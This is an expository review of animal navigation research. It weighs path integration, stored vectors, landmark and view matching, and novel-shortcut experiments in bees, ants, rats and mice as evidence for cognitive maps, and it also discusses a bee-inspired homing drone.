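Both kinds of subtraction remain possible, because the ants had walked to A. Cruse and Wehner proposed an experiment to distinguish them, in which the experimenter catches the animal as it leaves home, carries it to A, and lets it find A empty. In our landscape, the bee's running total would still be zero. If the bee subtracted that total from its stored vector to B, it would fly the whole vector, 400 m due north, and end up 300 m east of B. If it recognised A and subtracted the stored vector to A from the stored vector to B, it would fly straight to B.

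According to Voegeli and colleagues, nobody has yet run this experiment under well-controlled conditions in ants or bees. Preliminary, unpublished tests by Schwarz and Wehner on desert ants were negative. When the vector stored for a familiar place disagrees with the ant's running total, the ant follows the running total.

### Averaging home vectors

An animal might also get home from a new place by averaging stored vectors. Suppose the bee is halfway between A and B and sees landmarks it knows from each feeder. It recalls the home vector from A, (−300, 0), and the one from B, (0, −400). Their average is (−150, −200), which leads exactly to the hive. The bee would fly a new route home without working out where it was.

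Averaging works this well only between the places the bee knows. From the release site R, the same average would send the bee 53° south of west, but the hive is 22° south of west. Giving more weight to the vector from A could correct the heading but not the distance, because an average is never longer than the longest vector in it. The longest vector here is 400 m, and the hive is 539 m from R. Experimenters can therefore learn more by releasing an animal well outside the area between its training sites, as long as they record how far it flies before it starts to search.

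Menzel and colleagues proposed in 1998 that honeybees fly new routes home by integrating vectors they had learned separately. Patel and colleagues are cautious about such results because it is hard to know where a free-flying bee has been. A route that looks new to the experimenter may be one the bee learned from landmarks weeks earlier.

### Joining vectors end to end

Bouchekioua, Blaisdell and colleagues (2021), in *Spatial inference without a cognitive map*, give stored vectors a bigger role. They start from a kind of learning that Pavlov and others studied. If a dog learns that a light goes with a bell, and then that the bell goes with food, it may salivate at the light, although the light and food never occurred together. The bell joins the two memories. In their model, called higher-order path integration, a place can join two vectors in the same way.

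Each vector runs from one recognisable place to another. The animal can add two vectors only if one ends where the other begins. Our bee has a vector from A to the hive, (−300, 0), and one from the hive to B, (0, 400). The first ends at the hive, where the second begins, so the bee can add them to get (−300, 400), the course from A to B. It can store the result and use it in further sums. A bee carried to A could do this too, if it recognised A.

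The model's main evidence is a maze experiment that Roberts and colleagues published in 2007. Rats learned to travel between boxes at the ends of the arms of an enclosed, plus-shaped maze. They first travelled between two boxes, P and Q, and later from Q to a third box, S. The experimenters then closed the arms, put the rats in P and offered them two new outer alleys, one of which led to S. Rats that had made the trip from Q to S chose the correct alley, but rats that had eaten in S without ever travelling there from Q did not. No rat had gone from P to S, so none could have stored that vector directly, but it is the sum of the vectors from P to Q and from Q to S.

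Blaisdell and Cook taught pigeons where landmark T lay in relation to landmark L, and then where to find food in relation to T. When the pigeons later saw only L, they searched most often at the location given by combining the two relations.

Bouchekioua and colleagues argue that a cognitive map could not have guided the rats, because their place cells (cells that fire at particular locations) had never fired in the new alleys. This counts against a map made only of sequences of visited places, but not against a metric map, from which the rat could read off the direction from P to S without having visited the ground between them. The researchers propose a new maze in which their model predicts that rats will choose one particular alley and a place-cell map predicts that they will choose at random. A metric map would predict the same choice as their model, so the new maze could not distinguish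 between those two either.

### Bumblebees with two home vectors

An animal can join vectors at a recognised place only if it has stored them in long-term memory and can recall them there. Patel and colleagues tested whether bumblebees can do this. They clipped the bees' wings so that the bees had to walk, and let them forage for three days in a plain round arena 1.5 m across. The feeder was at the centre and the hive entrance was 50 cm from it, both out of sight below the floor. The only compass cue was a polarised light overhead. Polarised light gives an axis, such as north-south, without showing which end is which, so the researchers recorded the axis along which each bee ran.

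The experimenters turned the light by 90° before the tests. A bee using the running total from its walk out under the turned light would head back along the true axis between feeder and hive, while a bee following a home vector stored during training would head at right angles to that axis.

In one experiment, the researchers carried some bees from the hive entrance to the feeder, so these bees had no running total to use. They then moved every bee to an identical arena without a hive. The carried bees still ran in straight lines, mostly at right angles to the true axis, while bees that had walked to the feeder kept more to the true axis. The two groups differed significantly (p = 0.020), but the carried bees' headings were not clearly different from random (p = 0.172).

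In another experiment, six bees made ten trips each under the turned light. At first they searched mainly where the old vector led, but over the day they shifted to the real hive. To test whether bees had learned to trust the running total or had stored a new vector, the researchers repeated the procedure with 13 bees. Once a bee had gone the right way on two trips in a row, they carried it to the feeder for the next two. The carried bees had no running total but still ran mostly along the true axis (p = 0.0018, both trips combined), so they must have stored a new home vector. They also searched a little at the old position, which suggests they had kept the old vector as well.

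This is good evidence that a bumblebee can hold at least two home vectors in long-term memory and recall them at a familiar feeder. Both vectors belonged to the same feeder, though, and no bee had to travel between two feeding places. Patel and colleagues did not test whether bees add or subtract stored vectors. They point out that desert ants do not retrieve a stored vector at a familiar feeder, so the finding may not apply to other insects.

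### Is a set of vectors a map?

Patel and colleagues use the term "vector map" for a set of independent vectors, each tied to a familiar place, that the animal can add together. They present it as an alternative to the classical cognitive map. Voegeli and colleagues hesitate to apply even this term to ants, because they see no sign that ants tie stored vectors to any place other than the nest.

There is a good argument that a set of vectors that all start at the hive is already a map. The vectors are coordinates, with the hive at (0, 0). Subtracting any two gives the distance and direction between their end points, which is all that Gallistel's definition requires. The results must also be consistent, since the courses from A to B, from B to C and from C back to A always add up to zero. A set of vectors between neighbouring places is more like a labelled graph, because two chains that lead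 to the same place may imply different positions for it.

The test is whether the animal can subtract one stored vector from another. The animal in Cruse and Wehner's simulation has the coordinates of both feeders, but it can work out a course only from its own estimated position. It could not compare the distance from A to B with the distance from B to C before leaving home, and it takes the wrong course if someone moves it. By Shea's condition it does not use the relation between its memories of A and B, because nothing in the network responds to that relation. A bee that could recognise A and subtract any stored vector from any other would have a metric map in the sense used here, even if the map consisted of a few points with nothing between them and was little help in finding a way round a lake. Patel and colleagues may be right that a few hundred neurons could run such a system, but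 it would still be a map.

The distinction also weakens one of the four behavioural signatures. Suppose again that feeder B moves 300 m east and the bee discovers this on a flight from the hive. Under Cruse and Wehner's scheme, the bee replaces one stored vector, and its course to B is correct from every place it flies to by itself, including A. A change that spreads to many paths therefore rules out a separate memory for each path, but not a single stored vector for each place. The experimenter has to carry the bee to A to also rule out the second possibility.

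## Competing accounts of how animals use landmarks

When an experimenter carries a bee to feeder A, the bee's running total of distance and direction flown is zero, so where it flies next depends on what it perceives there. Landmarks could guide it in several ways, some requiring only a memory of what one object looks like and others a record of where many objects stand. The competing accounts predict different behavior when an experimenter moves a landmark, replaces it with a larger one or removes it.

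### Heading for a beacon

If a tall tree stands beside the feeder, the bee only has to remember what the tree looks like, see which way it lies and fly towards it. If an experimenter moved the tree, the bee would follow it to the wrong place, and if the tree were removed, the bee would have nothing to aim at. A taller tree would attract the bee from farther away but bring it to the same spot.

Researchers train bees to visit a distant feeder by placing it near the hive at first and moving it a little farther away between visits. Kheradmand and Nieh (2019), in *The Role of Landscapes and Landmarks in Bee Navigation*, explain that this works because foragers prefer the familiar look and smell of the feeder and its immediate surroundings to more distant landmarks.

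Many goals are hard to see until the animal is close. To reach one, it can go from beacon to beacon, like the squirrel with its brick house, tin shed and wooden fence. But beacon-following cannot explain how an animal finds an unmarked spot some distance from any landmark.

### Matching a snapshot

Honeybees can find a spot at a set distance from a landmark. Cartwright and Collett (1979), in *How Honey-Bees Know Their Distance from a Near-by Visual Landmark*, trained bees to collect sugar water from a large table surrounded by curtains, with one upright cylinder as the landmark. They often moved the cylinder and the food together, which changed the food's place on the table but not its distance from the cylinder. Every half hour they removed the food, put the cylinder somewhere new and filmed the bee's search for 30 seconds.

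Bees found food 17, 35 or 70 cm from the cylinder, and later searched farther from it if the food had been farther away. They were not returning to a fixed place on the table or simply flying to the cylinder.

To find out how bees judge their distance from a landmark, Cartwright and Collett trained one bee with food 35 cm from a cylinder 40 cm tall and 4 cm wide, then tested it with cylinders half and twice that size. From 35 cm, a cylinder 4 cm wide fills about 6.5° of the bee's view. One 8 cm wide fills the same angle from 70 cm, and one 2 cm wide fills it from 17.5 cm. A bee that remembered how large the cylinder looked should therefore search farther from the larger cylinder and closer to the smaller one. This bee's searches shifted in this way (p < 0.01).

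Cartwright and Collett's 1983 snapshot model explains this kind of search. While at the food, the bee stores something like a flat picture of where each landmark appears on its eye and how large it looks. When it returns, the bee pairs each landmark it sees with the nearest one in the picture. If a landmark appears too far to the left, the bee moves left, which shifts the landmark to the right in its view. If a landmark looks too small, the bee moves closer. It adds up the corrections from all the pairs, flies in the resulting direction and repeats this until its view matches the picture. It never works out where it is or how far away the landmarks are.

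The bee also needs to know which way it is facing, because a lone cylinder looks the same from every side and a ring of places around it would otherwise match the picture.

In this model, if all the landmarks move together, so does the place where the bee searches. If only one of several landmarks moves, it pulls the bee away from the old spot while the others pull it back. If one disappears, the bee can still navigate by the others, unless it relied on that landmark alone.

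Other bees searched at nearly the same distance whatever the size of the cylinder. In Senegal, Cartwright trained bees to choose a bottle cap 50 cm from a cylinder over another cap nearer or farther away. In the tests, Cartwright replaced the cylinder with one of a different size and left both caps empty. One cap was 50 cm away, and the other was roughly where the new cylinder would look as large as the old one had from 50 cm. The bees preferred the cap at 50 cm. They also preferred it when Cartwright raised the usual cylinder 10 cm above the table, so they weren't relying on the angle down to its base.

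Cartwright and Collett concluded that these bees used motion parallax. As a bee flies past, the image of a near object moves across its eye faster than the image of a far one. A still picture doesn't contain this information, so the simplest snapshot model does not fit these bees. They wouldn't need a map, though, because they could remember how fast the cylinder's image moved when they flew near the food.

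An older rival to the snapshot account is that bees find a place by how enclosed they are by landmarks. Anderson reported in 1977 that bees trained to a feeder inside a ring of tall cylinders searched, when the ring changed, wherever the cylinders surrounded them to a similar degree, rather than where each cylinder fell on its usual part of the eye. But bees can learn two arrays of landmarks that differ only in the arrangement of their colours, and search in the right place for each. They could not tell these arrays apart if they registered only how enclosed they were. Kheradmand and Nieh think bees are more likely to store the prominent features of a scene than the whole image.

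### Sliding one panorama over another

The snapshot model requires the bee to pick out landmarks from their background and pair them correctly. Panoramic view matching avoids this by comparing entire views. Suppose an ant stores the height of the skyline in N directions, starting straight ahead and going clockwise, as S₀, S₁, and so on. Later it sees a skyline with heights C₀, C₁, and so on. If it turns clockwise by k steps, the mismatch between what it sees and what it stored is

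r(k) = √[ (1/N) Σ (Cᵢ₊ₖ − Sᵢ)² ],

where the sum runs over all N directions and the count starts again from the beginning after a full circle. This is the root-mean-square difference between the two views, and its values for all the turns k make up the rotational image difference function. With a real image, the same formula compares the brightness of pixels instead of heights.

Say the ant stored a view while facing north towards its nest. It now stands a short distance from that spot, where the skyline looks slightly different. Skyline heights are in degrees above the horizon.

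| Direction | Height at the stored spot | Height at the new spot | Mismatch when the ant faces this way |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 10 | 10 | 3.5 |
| North-east | 20 | 15 | 13.2 |
| East | 40 | 45 | 19.7 |
| South-east | 30 | 25 | 22.4 |
| South | 10 | 10 | 24.2 |
| South-west | 0 | 5 | 23.5 |
| West | 0 | 0 | 20.3 |
| North-west | 10 | 10 | 13.2 |

If the ant arrives facing east, the 45° peak is straight ahead, where its stored view has a height of only 10°. The mismatch across all eight directions is 19.7. As the ant turns on the spot, the mismatch is smallest when it faces north. The heights then differ by 5° in four directions and match in the other four, so the mismatch is √(4 × 25 / 8) ≈ 3.5. Without using a compass, the ant has recovered the heading it had when it stored the view.

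The minimum remains after the ant moves because distant objects barely change direction. If the ant walks 20 m sideways, a hill 1 km away shifts by about 1°, whereas a tree that was 20 m straight ahead shifts by 45°. As long as distant features make up most of the skyline, the old heading still gives the best match.

The ant could also return to the stored spot by moving wherever the minimum gets smaller, because the minimum is zero at that spot and tends to grow as the ant moves away. Kheradmand and Nieh use "alignment image matching" for turning to find the best match, and "positional image matching" for working out one's location from how the current view differs from remembered ones.

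An animal that has stored suitable views can get home from a place it has never visited. *Preferred viewing directions of bumblebees (Bombus terrestris L.) when learning and approaching* (Hempel de Ibarra, Philippides and colleagues, 2009) describes how many bees and wasps look back at the nest during their first flights from it. Suppose an insect stores one view from each side of the nest while facing it. If an experimenter releases the insect farther out to the west, the scene will probably look most like the view from the west side, which it stored while facing east. If it turns until the scene best matches that view, it will face roughly towards home. This possibility is central to the dispute over displaced honeybees, for which Cheung and colleagues reconstructed the skyline.

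The method fails when nearby objects dominate the view. Suppose the tall shapes in the east are a clump of trees, and an experimenter carries the ant round to their far side. The heights, clockwise from north, might now be 10, 10, 0, 0, 10, 30, 40 and 20. The mismatch is about 25.5 when the ant faces north and lowest, at about 7.1, when it faces south. The ant therefore walks south, directly away from its nest, with a better match than most headings gave at the previous spot.

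The effect of changing a single landmark depends on how much of the skyline it occupies. At the stored spot, removing the 10° bump in the north-west leaves the minimum mismatch at north. Raising the eastern peak from 40° to 60° also leaves it there, although an ant trying to reduce the mismatch by moving might back away from the peak. Removing the eastern peak shifts the minimum to the north-east, so an ant following it would head 45° off course.

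A skyline that is flat in every direction does not distinguish one heading from another. Radar tracks show that bumblebees in a landscape without skyline cues often fly along paths and roads, so insects evidently can use other visual cues.

### Following a familiar route

Baddeley and colleagues showed in a 2012 model that an ant could use views to follow a route without storing a sequence of images. As the simulated ant first walks the route, a neural network learns the views it encounters. The network can then give any view a single score for how familiar it is. To repeat the route, the ant looks in different directions, takes a short step towards the most familiar view and looks again. The ant mostly faced forwards when it learned the route, so the most familiar view is usually the one that leads along it.

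Such an ant stores no distances, no order of places and no separate memory of its goal. If someone moved it from near the nest back to the start of its homeward route, it would walk the route again. It could not use its outward route to get home, because the views in that direction would be new to it. Moving all the landmarks along a stretch of the route would shift its path with them. Enlarging or removing one landmark might make every direction look less familiar without changing which looks most familiar. In a place that resembles nothing on the route, it would have no good basis for choosing a direction.

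The University of Freiburg's *Honey bees navigate more precisely than previously thought* (2026) shows how closely bees kept to their routes on 255 flights between a hive and a food source about 120 m away. The flights crossed farmland with hedges and a cornfield, and a tree stood in the direct line of flight. Andrew Straw's team attached a small reflective marker to each bee and followed it with a camera drone, which recorded its path in three dimensions.

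Each bee had its own route and followed it both out and back, often passing within a few centimetres of its earlier paths. A bee's path varied least near conspicuous features such as a tree and most over a cornfield, which looks much the same everywhere. Even there, according to the University of Freiburg, a bee strayed only a few degrees from its usual route.

Dead reckoning alone is unlikely to produce this pattern, because its errors would keep growing regardless of what was on the ground. A spread that shrinks near a tree suggests that the bees corrected their course when they could see the tree well. The flights also show that foragers know the direction of food more precisely than their waggle dances indicate. For food about 100 m away, the dance can be off by around 30°, but the foragers themselves fly much more accurately.

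The bees' individual routes are consistent with each bee learning the views along its own first successful flights. They are also consistent with each bee remembering snapshots at a few points, or a vector to follow from the tree. A bee with a map could also have a favourite route. To show that these bees lacked a map, the researchers would have had to move them off their routes or give them a reason to go somewhere else.

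### A drone that learns its way home

None of the view-based methods described so far gives the animal a distance to its goal. Ou, Hagenaars and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient robot navigation inspired by honeybee learning flights*, built a small drone that estimates both the direction and distance of home from a single panoramic image. Their system, Bee-Nav, imitates the short learning flights that honeybees make around the hive before they begin foraging.

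The drone first flies a series of loops close to home, taking pictures and tracking its home vector by dead reckoning. A neural network then learns to predict the home vector from each picture. It trains on the dead-reckoning estimates, so the drone doesn't need to be told its true position. The errors in these estimates are small on a short flight.

On a longer trip, the drone flies out and comes straight back by dead reckoning. When it reaches the position it has calculated as home, it is usually still some distance away, so it switches to using the network. It takes a picture, turns towards the network's estimate of where home is, and moves forward by an amount that depends on the estimated distance. Then it takes another picture.

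The network only has to work in the area where dead reckoning is likely to leave the drone. Ou and colleagues simulated 1,000 trips with errors like those of their drone, and 99% ended within a circle covering 3.84% of the area over which the drone flew. The figure was 3.4% for honeybees and 7.6% for desert ants, based on rough estimates of their errors.

The networks are tiny. One has 868 parameters (3.4 kB of memory) and the other has 10,820 (42.3 kB). In a 10 × 10 m arena, the drone came within 0.5 m of home on all 48 homing flights. It also succeeded on every complete trip of 30 to 110 m. For trips of 200 to 600 m over a large open field, the researchers put objects on the ground because there were no landmarks close by. The drone succeeded on 70% of these trips and did worst in strong wind, which tilted the camera. The researchers made only four or five complete flights in each environment,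 so these percentages are rough.

Ou and colleagues also compared the network with older view-matching methods in simulated forests. One method used a single snapshot taken at home. The drone tried a short move in each of four directions, rotated the image at each place to find the smallest mismatch, and moved in the direction that reduced the mismatch. This worked less well the more the scene differed from the snapshot. Another method stored all 147 pictures from the learning flight, each with its home vector, and averaged the vectors of the three best-matching pictures. The network was more accurate than either method. It brought the drone home every time from within the learned area's 10 m radius, and in some forests from 25 m away. When it failed, the drone typically got stuck near a tree that blocked its view.

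Without a map, the drone can leave home, wander, return by a direct path it has never flown, and correct its errors near home. Ou and colleagues say that Bee-Nav has no cognitive map under the common definition, because it learns only the area around home and uses the home vector directly to steer.

The network supplies much of the information in a small metric map, since the home vectors from two spots are enough to calculate the course between them. But like the animal in Cruse and Wehner's simulation, the drone never relates one spot to another, so it does not use this information as a map. Ou and colleagues suggest extending the system to store several places and take shortcuts between them by vector subtraction. They expect this to be harder with neurons alone than with ordinary computer code.

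The drone's success is much weaker evidence about how bees get home. In most of the experiments, a laptop trained the network after the learning flight, using 360 rotated copies of each picture. The loops followed a pattern modelled on wasps because it gave better results than a simple spiral. The drone also had no compass, while bees can take their direction from the sky.

Ou and colleagues offer one piece of evidence from bees. Their theory predicts that an animal will fly a winding path near home if it learned its home vectors from imperfect dead reckoning, and they found such paths in a preliminary reanalysis of recorded honeybee flights. They acknowledge that winding paths could have other causes, and propose interfering with a bee's dead reckoning during its learning flights to see whether its later returns change. That would be a much better test of their theory than the resemblance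 between the drone's path and a bee's.

### Landmarks as reference points on a map

An animal with a map can use landmarks to work out where it is, then set a course for any place on the map. For example, the bee at release site R, 500 m east and 200 m north of the hive, might see a tower due north and a barn due east, which its map places at (500, 700) and (900, 200). Because the tower is due north, the bee must be 500 m east of the hive, and because the barn is due east, it must be 200 m north. The bee can then subtract its position, (500, 200), from that of any goal to find the goal's distance and direction. Feeder A, for instance, is about 283 m to the south-west.

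This requires the bee to recognise each landmark from a new angle, and Kheradmand and Nieh note that we don't know whether bees can do this. It also requires a compass and a record of the landmarks' positions in the same frame of reference as the hive and the feeders. *Insect navigation en route to the goal* suggests that a bee at a feeder could instead recall a home vector tied to the scene there. But the bee has never started a flight at R, so it might have no such vector for that site.

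Enlarging the barn should make no difference to a bee that uses the map in this way, because the barn's direction stays the same. If the barn disappeared, the bee could use another landmark. With only the tower, the bee would know only that it was somewhere on a line running south from the tower.

Moving the barn is a more revealing test. If the experimenter moves it 100 m north, the bee at R sees it 14° north of due east. The bee's map still shows the barn in its old position, so the bee concludes that it is at (500, 100), which is 100 m south of its real position. If it then flies by dead reckoning, it will end up 100 m north of its goal, whether that is the hive, feeder A or feeder B. A bee that steers by a separate snapshot for each goal would not be expected to make the same error for all of them, because the barn may be prominent in one snapshot and absent from another.

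The experimenter would have to keep the bee from correcting itself near the goal, perhaps by recording only the first part of its flight. With a third landmark on its map, the bee could notice that the three directions do not meet at a single point, and it might then ignore the barn.

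## The novel-shortcut test

A novel shortcut is evidence for a map only if the experiment rules out dead reckoning, stored vectors and beacons. The most famous shortcut experiment, the sunburst maze, did not rule them out.

### The sunburst maze

In *Studies in Spatial Learning. I. Orientation and the Short-Cut*, Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish (1946) proposed that a rat expects food at location L if, when its usual path is blocked and others are open, it takes the one that points straight at L. They wanted a stricter definition because if expecting food at L only means that a hungry rat will run down the path it learned, then an expectation is just a habit. They ran the experiment to find out whether any rats met the stricter definition.

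The experiment used 56 female rats. Each rat crossed a round table 91 cm wide and entered a walled alley on the far side. Beyond the alley it turned left, right and right again onto a path 1.5 m long, with food at the end. A 5-watt desk lamp, the only light in the room, stood 15 cm behind the food box and shone back along this last path. After four days of training, each rat had made only five complete runs from the start.

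On the fifth day, the experimenters blocked the end of the alley and removed everything beyond it except the lamp. They surrounded the table with new paths 10° apart. Twelve were 1.8 m long, and six more on the left were 61 cm long because the room was too small for longer ones. A choice counted when the rat reached the end of a long path.

Three rats made no choice within six minutes. The other 53 chose as follows. The paths are listed from left to right, and the blocked alley was between paths 10 and 9. The counts are calculated from percentages in Kim (2022), *A historical examination of the evidence for cognitive maps*, a review of the sunburst experiments.

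| Path | 12 | 11 | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rats | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 19 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 9 |
| Share | 2% | 4% | 8% | 2% | 8% | 6% | 36% | 4% | 4% | 2% | 9% | 17% |

Path 6 ended 10 cm from where the entrance to the food box had been. Nineteen rats took it, compared with the four or five expected by chance. Only five took the paths on either side of the alley, which a rat in the habit of using the alley might be expected to take. The rats took about three and a half minutes on average to choose, and every one explored more than one path first.

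The scoring may have contributed to the result. Eight rats chose one of the short paths on the left, and the experimenters ignored those choices and counted each rat's next one. *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on* points out that the short paths all led away from the food, so leaving them out biased the remaining choices towards it. Scent may also have influenced the rats' choices. The experimenters turned the table top after each rat so that the next could not track it, but they had nailed the long paths in place, and a popular path could have kept the smell of earlier rats.

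### The lamp

The more obvious problem is that the lamp was still shining from behind the place where the food had been, so the rats could have run towards it. Tolman and his colleagues anticipated this objection. They replied that in training the rats had met the light head-on along the last path, whereas path 6 was at 50° to that path. If the rats had generalised from the old view of the lamp to the new one, they should also have chosen paths 5 and 7, where the angles were 40° and 60°, but only five rats did.

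This is a reasonable argument against the idea that the rats were repeating a learned response to one particular view of the lamp. But it does little to rule out that they saw the only light in a dark room, remembered eating beside it, and went there, since a rat setting off along path 6 had the lamp more or less in front of it.

The map explanation also has trouble accounting for how few rats chose paths 5 and 7. Kim credits Gentry, Brown and Kaplan with making this point in 1947. All the paths looked the same, so a rat with a rough idea of where the food was should often have picked a neighbour of path 6. Kim suggests that either the rats were remarkably good at telling the paths apart or the peak at path 6 was an accident. If each rat chose independently, 19 out of 53 is far too many for an accident, but the choices were not independent if the rats followed one another's scent.

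Tolman and his colleagues thought the other 34 rats had not had enough training to learn where the food was, an explanation that was easy to test.

### Attempts to repeat the result

Gentry, Brown and Kaplan repeated the experiment with all 18 paths at full length. None of their rats took path 6, and 37.5% took one of the two paths beside the alley. After nine extra training runs, still no rats took path 6. Using a 40-watt bulb or moving the lamp to the other side of the room did not change this either.

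In 1948 Gentry, Brown and Lee trained 80 rats in a maze with eight choice points until the average rat made only 0.35 errors per run, then blocked the route and offered ten new paths. Only 5% took the path that led most directly to the food. More than half took one of two paths close to the blocked one, although these pointed away from the food.

Birch and Korn (1958) kept the short paths on the left, as in the original, and still could not reproduce the result. After 20 more training runs, the lamp began to affect the rats' choices. When the experimenters moved it to the left, every rat that made a final choice chose a path to the left of the alley. The extra training that Tolman and his colleagues recommended seems to have taught these rats to follow the lamp.

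Young and colleagues removed the lamp as a cue in 1967. They lit the maze from inside, sealed it so that the rats could not see out, and carried the rats to it in an opaque box. The rats still preferred the paths on the right, where the food had been. They may have been using a map, or they may have learned to turn right, because the training route had two right turns and only one left. Young and colleagues then trained another group on a route with an extra left turn, making two each way, and the preference for the right disappeared. Kim notes that Tolman could have replied that a maze with no view out favours learning turns over learning places. Even so, a rat with a map should have gone towards the food after either kind of training.

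Wilson and Wilson (2018), in *Failure to demonstrate short-cutting in a replication and extension*, tested people in virtual copies of the maze, with 20 in each group. When a light marked the goal in both training and test, path 6 was the most popular choice, at 20%. Without the light, only one person in 20 took path 6, and seven took a path beside the blocked corridor. The last group trained with the light and was tested with it moved by 90°. These people did not consistently follow either the light or the original direction of the goal.

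In *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on*, Duvelle and Grieves cover 47 experiments from 13 published studies, including the original, and sort the results by what the subjects mainly did.

| Main result | Share of experiments |
|---|---|
| Chose paths next to the training route | 32% |
| Showed no preference | 26% |
| Took the shortcut more often than chance | 17% |
| Chose some other, unremarkable path | 13% |
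| Repeated a previously rewarded response | 6% |
| Followed the light | 6% |

Several of the successes are doubtful. One came from a group of four blind rats, another did not recur later in the same study, and the successes in humans depended on the light. Ritchie, one of the original experimenters, later tested rats bred from the same strains and did not find significant shortcutting either.

The light seldom guided choices in later experiments, so it may not explain Tolman and his colleagues' result, but it is still a good reason not to count that result as evidence of a map. Kim thinks stimulus-response theory may explain rats' behaviour in this maze better than a map does. The preference for paths near the training route fits that view, though the many experiments with no clear preference support neither theory.

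### Three simpler explanations

In his 1996 review, Andrew Bennett named three ways an animal could take what looks like a novel shortcut without a map. It may have travelled the path before, unobserved, used dead reckoning, or recognised a familiar landmark from a new angle and moved towards it. These explanations could account for the honeybee shortcuts Gould reported and for the results of the best-known experiments with mammals.

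Chapuis and Varlet (1987) led dogs on a leash from a starting point to a piece of hidden meat and back, then to a second piece and back. Once free, a dog would usually run to one piece and cut across to the other. Because the dog had walked both routes, dead reckoning and a stored vector could explain this shortcut. The dog could also have recognised a bush near the second piece and run to it.

Hamsters have done well in open arenas, and Jacobs and Menzel accept that the animals can take shortcuts. But hamsters are good at dead reckoning, even in the dark, so a hamster that walks to one food site by itself could get to another in the same way as the dogs.

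The hardest case to explain away is a chimpanzee experiment that Emil Menzel (not the bee researcher Randolf Menzel) reported in 1973. One person carried a young chimpanzee around a large outdoor enclosure while another hid 18 pieces of food. When released, the chimpanzee found most of the food. It did not retrace the route on which it had been carried, and it collected the pieces in an order that kept its journey short.

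Dead reckoning is an unlikely explanation, since the chimpanzee would have had to track its own movement while someone else carried it and store a vector for each of 18 places. The other two explanations are more plausible. The chimpanzees knew the enclosure and had probably walked many of the paths before. They could also see much of it at once, so a chimpanzee that remembered food under one tree and in one clump of grass could look around and go to whichever was nearest. The efficient order suggests that it compared distances, but it could have compared them by eye.

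### Shortcuts that rats had already travelled

Dudchenko and Grieves (2013), in *Cognitive maps and spatial inference in animals*, tested whether earlier experience of a path affects whether rats take it as a shortcut. They adapted a task in which children had inferred how neighbouring places were related. Eight rats made 110 training runs through a series of four square boxes joined by alleys. When the experimenters blocked the usual route, the rats did not take the shortcut. They failed again after further training with platforms visible from one another.

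In a third experiment, some of the 11 new rats were allowed to explore the shortcut beforehand but found no food there. Only those rats took it later. This is latent learning, but the rats may have learned only where the alley led.

Dudchenko and Grieves conclude that rats cannot make a novel spatial inference, but that conclusion is too strong. The rats in Roberts and colleagues' plus-shaped maze inferred something about an alley they had never taken, even if they did not need a map to do it.

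More than one laboratory has found that previous experience matters. Jacobs and Menzel report that in mazes made of closed tunnels, rats can take a shortcut when a known route is blocked, but in most cases only if they have already been through it. They suspect that the tunnels are part of the reason. Wild rats live in burrows but also forage over hundreds of metres in the open, where they can use odours and wind. A rat might use its map above ground and rely on well-learned routes below. Experimenters build tunnels to keep out beacons, but the tunnels may also keep out the information a rat uses to find its position on a map.

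### Mice that ran from one food site to another

Xu, Girardi-Schappo and colleagues (2024) reported in *Shortcutting from self-motion signals reveals a cognitive map in mice* that mice formed a map without landmarks. They hid food in one of 100 holes in the floor of a round arena 120 cm across. Each mouse walked in from its own home cage, which the experimenters could attach at any of four entrances. They washed and turned the floor between trials, and spread crumbled food beneath it to mask the smell of the hidden food.

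Mice that came in by a different entrance each time did not learn where the food was, although the walls had pictures to guide them. Mice that always used the same entrance learned quickly. Over 14 trials, their average time to reach the food fell from 255 seconds to 7, and the length of their path fell from 18 times the direct distance to 1.4 times.

To find out how these mice located the food, the researchers moved the home cage to another entrance. The mice ran to where the food would have been if the arena had turned with them. They were using the distance and direction from the entrance and ignoring the pictures. Other mice learned the task in complete darkness.

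The shortcut test used eight mice and two food sites. The mice first learned to find food at site A, then at site B while A stayed empty. In the test, both sites were empty. Five mice went to B and then to A, two went to A and then to B, and one went from B back to the entrance before going to A. All eight mice visited A even though they had not been fed there for four days, so they remembered it.

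Xu and colleagues report that no mouse had gone first to B and then to A in training, because the mice went home after eating at B. But three of the five mice that took the shortcut had sometimes checked A during that training, found it empty and run directly to B, so in the test they ran a familiar path in reverse. Only the other two took the shortcut without any recorded direct trip between the sites. (Xu and colleagues also state that the mouse that returned to the entrance had taken the route from B to A in training, which is hard to reconcile with their claim that none had.) The three mice may have taken a novel shortcut the first time they ran from A to B, but the experiment was not designed to test that trip.

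A further experiment counts against Bennett's landmark explanation. The researchers trained another eight mice on two sites, A and B, with no pictures on the walls, and then let them in from the opposite side. These mice ran to the place corresponding to B and from there to the place corresponding to A. A smell or a mark at the real site A would not have led them there.

A mouse at B could, however, get to A by dead reckoning. It has just walked to B from the entrance, so it could subtract its running total from a single stored vector, as Cruse and Wehner's simulated animal does to get from one feeder to another.

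Krishnan and Cowan, in *Navigation*, a commentary published with the study, consider another explanation, that the mice had memorised a sequence of movements. A mouse with only such sequences would have had to go home from B before setting out for A, so the direct trips count against this. But they then take the shortcut as evidence of a map, without asking whether a running total and one stored vector would be enough. Cowan was also the study's reviewing editor.

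The paper's title made a stronger claim by the end of review, but the case for calling this a map had not become stronger. The May and September 2024 versions had the subtitle "quantifying trajectories and active sensing in an open maze". The final version, from November, had "reveals a cognitive map in mice" in its title. The September abstract had already claimed, in the same words as the final abstract, that the mice generated a cognitive map.

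Other claims became more careful. One reviewer of the May version, *Shortcutting from self-motion signals*, objected to the claim that mice could learn the food's location without outside cues, because a mouse could correct its running total by checking the entrance or the wall. The September version listed a fixed starting place as one of the requirements. In the last revision, Xu and colleagues added a warning that mice might well use landmarks in more natural conditions, where finding food is urgent. They also suggested that to run from B to A, a mouse has to transform the coordinates of its map so that B becomes the starting point, though they called this idea entirely speculative in their reply to the editors. A mouse could get the same result without a map by subtracting the running total.

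### What a shortcut test needs

*Higher-Order Conditioning in the Spatial Domain* gives four criteria for a good test. The animal must take the new path on its first attempt, the path must not follow from previously rewarded behaviour, no cue paired with the goal may be available, and simple dead reckoning must not explain the choice. The paper describes a rat experiment in which the experimenters tried to meet these criteria by covering the maze, turning it to a random direction before each trial, carrying the rats to it in an opaque box, playing white noise and washing the floor with vinegar.

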